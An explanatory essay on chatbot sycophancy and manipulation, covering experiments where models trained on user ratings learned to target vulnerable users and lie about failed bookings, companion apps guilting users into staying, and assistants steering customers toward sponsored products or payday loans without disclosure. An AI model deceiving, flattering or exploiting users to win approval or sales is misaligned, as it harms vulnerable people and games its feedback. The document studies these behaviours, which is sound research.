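The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated a more serious version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users in four settings, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training.

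- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drinking, and gives high ratings to a chatbot that encourages it.
- **Booking assistance.** The chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but its booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions it.
- **Action advice.** The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. If he does it, the simulation gives him a good experience, which can raise his later ratings.
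- **Political questions.** The user's question reveals his opinion, and he likes agreement.

Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so that no situation came up twice. Language models also played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. After each round, the team treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. It then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes a model more likely to write answers like the thumbs-up examples and less likely to write ones like the thumbs-down examples. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the team repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

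Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained chatbot called her plan clever. The booking assistant learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

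Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with groups in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on its advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

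A rough calculation shows why exploiting vulnerable users raises a chatbot's ratings and why a developer might miss it. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and want to be indulged, the other 98% want responsible answers, and every user gives 8 points to the kind of answer they want and 3 to the other kind. A chatbot that is responsible with everyone averages (0.98 × 8) + (0.02 × 3) = 7.9, and one that indulges everyone averages 3.1. One that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the answers it wants averages 8.0, so exploiting the vulnerable users raises the average by only a tenth of a point.

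Removing words like "gullible" from the profiles did not stop the model from targeting gameable users. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of character. When the opening situations did not differ between the two groups, the model still distinguished them from the conversation, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

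### Attempted fixes

The team first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made them look safer than they were. Those tests were also poor at detecting the effects of the harmful training. In many cases scores did not change after it, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

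The second fix used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. The team tried four versions of this filter, including one that used written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter caught the obvious cases, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them instead. This is arguably worse, because users may never learn why they lost interest in a trip, whereas they would eventually discover that they had no ticket.

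The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive the user for their supposed benefit. Carroll and colleagues' test of intent asks whether one can understand a system as planning its influence. The written reasoning is possible evidence of such planning, but Williams and colleagues point out that it may not reflect what actually produces the model's answers.

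This early demonstration used small models and simulated users. The booking tool always failed, and the team accepts that it was unrealistic to make harmful choices lead to good experiences. The demonstration shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a real product. Evidence from real people is less dramatic. In the same year, Wen and colleagues found that training on human evaluators' approval could teach models to mislead those evaluators about factual and programming questions.

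For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The model became more sycophantic, and OpenAI's standard tests did not detect the change. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. It found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could give a chatbot the kind of user profile that the simulated chatbot exploited.

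### What flattery does to people's judgment

The best evidence on how sycophancy affects users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The team also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one post, described by The Decoder, somebody had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

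The team tested these models between March and August 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. In a 2026 passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The two sets of figures measure different things, so they do not show whether sycophancy has fallen.

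Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table compares participants who got approval with those who got disapproval.

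| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to participants' judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much, so labelling replies as AI-written is unlikely to protect people from flattery.

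People also preferred the approving replies, rating them between 9% and 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to consult the same chatbot again. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, which makes its influence at least partly hidden under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. However, that definition also requires someone to have intended the influence.

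The effect sizes in the table are hard to interpret. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report instructing one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared praise with condemnation. They did not include a neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving way to the critical chatbot. Nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chat, so some of the participants who came away feeling justified may have been right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgment because Reddit's readers had at least reached a verdict on them.

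### Whether flattery pays

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy, because it attracts users. Their experiments support this for a single conversation, as does OpenAI's trial, in which people liked the update. But Cheng's team randomly gave participants either approval or disapproval, and participants might have preferred a frank but friendly adviser to either. The team also asked participants what they intended to do, but did not check whether they came back.

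The withdrawal of the update suggests that flattery can also make users trust a company less. Someone who wants to know whether her code works or her plan is sound can't find out from a chatbot that praises everything, and once she notices this, she has less reason to pay for it. The 2025 preprint likewise suggests that people may stop preferring sycophancy when they can recognize it.

This probably gives a company good reason to remove flattery that users notice, and less reason to remove the rest. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that caused the outcry. Even the least sycophantic of the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions far more often than people did, according to The Decoder. Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o therefore may not have ended the sycophancy, though it ended the scandal. Advertising inside ChatGPT may further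 weaken the incentive to remove flattery, since it means OpenAI gains more from long conversations. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare how long people keep using, and paying for, a flattering and a candid version of the same chatbot. OpenAI could run that test, but it doesn't report one in either of its accounts of the update.

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They argue that it broke consumer protection laws by harming children and misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. Their central claim about design is that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*,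 2026). The states say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Florida had sued in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

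OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", which include parental controls and reminders to take a break, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI has some grounds for objecting to being singled out. An earlier letter from attorneys general complaining of "sycophantic and delusional" outputs also named Google, Meta, Anthropic and others, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

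Levy also reports OpenAI's figures that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. These figures are a reasonable answer to the suggestion that ChatGPT absorbs most teenagers' time, but they are weak evidence about the more serious allegations, which concern a minority. The experiment in which 2% of users were gameable showed that a chatbot can treat nearly everyone well and still seriously harm a few.

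The states have yet to prove their claims, and OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update could help either side. The accounts show that the company rewarded its model for pleasing users and released the update despite some testers' doubts. But they also describe the sycophancy as an accident that OpenAI corrected within days, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to win users' trust and exploit it.

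### Human agency in the Model Spec

Two weeks after the suits, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent (which OpenAI calls the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, care, and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The update also adds default behaviours meant to support human agency.

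For someone seeking advice, a chatbot that aims to support her agency is better than one that aims for her approval, because it can tell her something she would rather not hear. Faithfulness to her intent can still conflict with honesty. If a woman says she has decided to leave her job and wants encouragement, faithfulness might favour giving it, while honesty might favour mentioning that her savings will last only two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar in substance to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

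*OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) that relays a Reuters report, says that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec and is exploring training methods to make them do so. Those methods matter at least as much as the Spec's contents. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update whose training rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings.

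## Companion apps that try to stop users from leaving

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.ai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Chai offer a choice of characters. Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, found that such companions can make people feel less lonely. He and two colleagues later examined what the apps do when a user says goodbye.

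### How the apps earn money

The apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) explain in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. At the time of their study, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all five apps sold premium extras. Sessions on companion apps are often as long as those on gaming platforms, but many users eventually stop using the apps. A company can therefore earn more by lengthening each session or by keeping users for more months. Subscription income depends on keeping users, and their attachment to their companions helps with this. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier study by De Freitas mentioned in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

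Long user sessions do not guarantee that a companion app's business is secure. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the commentator Markus Brinsa describes a bankruptcy filing and a $10 million bid for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. If his account is right, those private conversations are now part of what the company has for sale.

Unlike users of a video app, some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of those with a wellness companion called Flourish, and in 11.8% of those from their own loneliness research. The rate was above half in the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that she is about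 to leave while there is still time to change her mind. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that an app that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" that moment.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

The team audited Flourish and the five apps above. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper calls the goodbyes "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The team recorded the companion's reply and repeated the process with a new account or conversation until it had 200 replies from each app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team chose companions at random from the popular characters on the screen.

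Two of the authors sorted the replies into six kinds of manipulation.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Guilt ("emotional neglect") | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
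| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says she is not going | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if she had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The study's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would give 31%. Some press reports, such as Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap*, gave 43%, which does not match the current version of the paper.

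The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they might both have counted too many replies as manipulative. A human friend who says "You're leaving already?" is often just being polite. Without any of the replies in that category, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still count as manipulative, including pleas and threats that few people would consider polite.

### Why people stayed

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, most of them taken word for word from the audit. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange on a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would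 be to stop using the app and to criticize it to others.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app | Would speak ill of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Guilt | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

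All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The study's most quoted result, a 14-fold increase in engagement, refers to the number of messages people sent after a "fear of missing out" reply. The increase is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The same reply kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer.

Some of the gain probably comes from ordinary turn-taking. The neutral reply wished people a peaceful day and closed the conversation, while the "one more thing" reply required an answer from anyone who wanted to hear what the thing was. A friendly question about their evening would have been a useful comparison. The participants also did not choose when to leave, since the researchers told them to say goodbye after 15 minutes.

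But most people who kept chatting still wanted to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. When the chatbot described seizing one participant by the arm, they offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

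Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply, and their ratings suggest that curiosity explains much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Under every tactic, angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which fits people sending a short protest. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. These findings are weaker evidence than the times in the table, because the team could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings.

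In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply after a 15-minute chat expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who got a neutral reply (57 against 58 out of 100), but they were much more curious (68 against 52). The results were similar after only five minutes, so the effect does not depend on a long attachment. Guilt might depend on one, because people have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. The study does not show how "I need you" affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

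### Minutes gained, customers lost

A rough calculation shows that a small rise in the number of users who leave out of resentment would cancel the income gained from longer sessions. Suppose an app earns advertising income in proportion to time spent, and 10% of its users leave each month. The average user then stays for 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 months and brings in ten times the monthly income per user. If a guilt trip at the end of every 15-minute session added 26 seconds, income would rise by about 3%, but the developer would lose money overall if monthly departures rose above roughly 10.3%. For a curiosity hook that adds 82 seconds, or 9%, the break-even point would be about 10.9%. The real gains would be smaller, since most sessions end without a goodbye, and a subscription app would earn nothing directly from the extra seconds.

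Guilt, pressure and restraint look bad for business because they made people markedly more inclined to abandon the app and complain about it. People who read the guilt and restraint replies were also more willing to hold the company legally liable. "Fear of missing out" kept people longest and had no significant effect on any of these ratings, so a company that cares only about income would keep it and drop the other three. De Freitas came close to saying this when he advised apps that make money from engagement to reconsider the tactics or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others".

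He also said in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. However, participants did rate the "one more thing" message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they did not hold it against the app. Noticing may still help users, because people who sense manipulative intent feel less pulled in by curiosity, according to a summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

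All of these findings are based on what people said they would do after reading one exchange on a fictional app. Actual cancellations would be much better evidence, and the companies have those figures.

### Written in, learned or copied

De Freitas and colleagues do not know where the tactics come from, or whether the apps' designers know how common they are. Their paper includes no replies from the companies. The researchers infer that the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges, but that default could have arisen in several ways.

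These tactics may come from the chatbot's instructions. A developer could instruct the chatbot to keep users talking, and on some apps the instructions may come from other users, since Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. If someone creates a jealous boyfriend, the model will probably act jealous when a user tries to leave. User-created characters cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Replika has no similar collection of them and still had a rate of 31%.

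The apps may also have learned the tactics in training, as GPT-4o learned to flatter. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real logs and found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, preceded conversations more than twice as long as usual. Training that rewarded length might therefore favour romance and neediness, whether or not they caused the extra length.

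The third possibility is that the models copied human talk, since they learn from text in which people put off leaving and lovers beg each other to stay. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm their users, finds familiar plots in chatbot conversations, including ones in which the AI falls in love with its user or is a lonely young person's only loyal friend. Chatbots can stay in character even when asked whether they are human. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips describes putting that question to an Oscar Wilde character on Character.ai in November 2026. It replied, "I am quite human, I assure you".

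The differences between apps do not settle the matter. Flourish, which focuses on well-being and is a public benefit corporation, shows that a developer can avoid these farewells. But it is only one app, and it may also use a different model or instructions. Advertising does not predict the rates well either, since Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the other five apps.

Access to the companies' systems would reveal much more about why the apps plead with users to stay. If the pleading stopped when an engineer removed the instructions and character descriptions, somebody had written it into them. If it was rare in the original model but common after further training on the company's own data, the model had learned it from that training, and the reward used would show whether longer conversations were the aim. If the original model already pleaded when simply asked to play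 a friend, copying from its training text would be the most likely source. Outsiders can attempt part of this by giving the same bland character to several apps and models. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for models acting as companions, includes a dialogue in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lets a user leave without protest. One dialogue can't show how often this happens, but the same method could measure it.

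Even if an app's pleading is copied, the company becomes responsible for it once it knows about the pleading and leaves it in place. Klenk argues that indifference to the user's reasons is enough for manipulation, whereas Susser and colleagues would ask whether anyone meant to exploit her.

### The rules in late 2026

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires an operator to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law has no rule about farewells, so a companion could give a teenager the required reminder and then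 plead with him to stay.

By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those of California, New York and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require a crisis procedure and disclosure that the chatbot is an AI. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that disclosure does not address the real problem, because very few users think they are talking to a person. The experiments support her view, since participants were polite to Jessie even though they knew it was an AI.

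Some newer laws address how chatbots respond when users try to leave, but only for minors. From 1 January 2027, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require operators to take reasonable measures against simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete an account. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), Oregon will bar messages that simulate emotional distress in the same situation. These clauses describe the guilt tactic almost exactly, but they do not obviously cover "one more thing", which expresses no distress. Washington's restriction on statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" might cover it, though a company could argue that nobody designed its chatbot's statements for that purpose.

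New York's new law leaves less room for that defence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits, regardless of intent, twelve features for minors, including emotional appeals, flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions. Operators must withhold these features from every user until they have established that the user is an adult. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

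*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed and says companies might have to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The objection has some force because the law's definition covers general-purpose assistants as well as companions. Brinsa also relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child confides in a chatbot and it answers that it is proud of her for speaking up, a regulator might treat the reply as either kind support or banned flattery. California took a more procedural approach in September 2026, with a second law that requires risk assessments and independent audits.

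The experiments tested adults, whom the laws' farewell rules do not protect. De Freitas and colleagues leave the effect on adolescents for future research.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information, with a particular interest in children. The inquiry is a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and the FTC appears not to have published any findings by late 2026. The FTC's chairman said the study would help the agency understand how the firms develop their products, which is the information needed to find out where the manipulative farewells come from. But of the five apps whose farewells the audit found manipulative, only Character.ai belongs to a company that received an order.

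## Shopping assistants told to sell: advertising inside chatbots

The developer of a companion app benefits when users keep talking. If a chatbot carries advertising, its developer can also benefit when users buy a particular product. Many people now ask chatbots what to buy, and a chatbot can choose a product, describe it and answer doubts about it in the same conversation.

### How advertising reached chatbots

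Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that OpenAI postponed its advertising plans on 2 December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, then announced them on 16 January 2026. Its test began in the United States on 9 February. By the end of August, advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

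OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", meaning that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says that advertisements are labeled and kept separate from answers, and that advertisers do not see users' conversations. The test covered logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. Free users could opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages.

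The conversation determines which advertisement appears. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants, runs an auction and places the winning advertisement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) adds that the auction is second-price and weighted by relevance. Usually, this means the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead. Suppose a user asks about supper. A meal-kit firm bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a casino bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5. The meal-kit firm wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.67 a click. The weighting spares the user some irrelevant advertisements. But OpenAI would earn more if its answer also steered her towards meal kits,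 so she relies on the company to keep its promise not to do that.

Other companies have different rules for advertising. According to Qiu and Mei, Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answer, where an "ad voice" explains how they relate to the conversation. Google allows ads above and below AI Overviews and, in some markets, inside them. Perplexity says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

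### A bookseller with a favourite

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what a chatbot can do when its instructions don't separate advice from advertising. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books on offer were "sponsored", so on average these were no better or worse than the rest.

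Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. In the mildest version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally. In another, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Two more versions kept that instruction, but one added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other told the chatbot to hide its intent.

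| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

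Chance would give about 20%. The instruction to persuade added 34 points, while moving from search to chat made no significant difference. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so a shop could probably have got this result with any of them.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants failed mostly because they didn't notice any bias. Under open persuasion, only 22.3% sensed any steering, but those who did were right about the books 80.1% of the time. The score for the labelled version is harder to interpret, because someone may have seen the label and still answered that the chatbot was not biased.

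Labels seem to have protected people very little, though a moderate benefit is still possible. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The two groups were also in separate studies, one in January and one in February.

In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books in superlatives, tied them to the reader's stated tastes and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Disparaging the other books predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored ones did, but this is only a correlation because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. They rarely fabricated anything outright. Chatbots told to be subtle described the other books more fully and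 made about a third fewer sales, but still far more than placement alone produced.

### Did the readers lose anything?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Depending on the condition, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created real conviction, since people pushed into a book they did not want should have been more likely to take the money. This counts against the assumption that steering must leave buyers worse off.

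However, the test was not very sensitive. Nearly two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40, so few can have cared much about which book they got. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of two decades, and the chatbot searched it for titles that matched each request, so a sponsored book picked at random from the results was likely to be decent. People who chatted enjoyed the experience more than those who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

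The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. Most people who had kept their book stood by it, as Salvi and colleagues stress, but the share keeping it fell five points from about 35%, equivalent to one in seven of them changing their minds. Those who changed their minds had learned nothing new about the plot or the author, so either they now discounted the chatbot's praise or they disliked how it had persuaded them.

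Readers therefore lost little that this experiment could measure, since they paid nothing and the sponsored books were as good as the others. The harm would be clearer for writers whose books the chatbot disparaged only because of a random draw. But readers could still object to how they came to like a book, as Franklin and colleagues argue about acquired tastes. The version with hidden intent also comes close to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, since the influence was deliberate and concealed, and relied on people's trust in the adviser. Financial harm is easier to find when the sponsored product costs more.

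### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, built that drawback into their experiment. They gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant, with instructions that suggested favouring certain airlines that paid the company a commission. A simulated customer asked for a flight, and the options were a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at almost half the price.

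Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The instruction was only a suggestion and allowed the models to put the customer first, so these differences reflect how each model resolves the conflict when the instructions don't settle it. Even when the researchers told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

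Models also treated rich and poor customers differently. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues fitted this formula to the recommendations:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

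Here α is the model's basic leaning, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80. A model like this follows the suggestion unless the customer obviously can't afford the purchase, rather than maximising the company's profit.

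In a second test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline and wanted to book. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 88% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The team detected no false statements about the flights, but on average, 65% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of replies that mentioned the flight. The paper calls this concealment, though leaving something out doesn't require a plan to hide it.

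The most troubling test concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A customer in serious financial difficulty asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did so. The other nine models promoted the lenders in at least 60% of replies, even though they could have declined without violating the instructions.

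### What a customer can do about it

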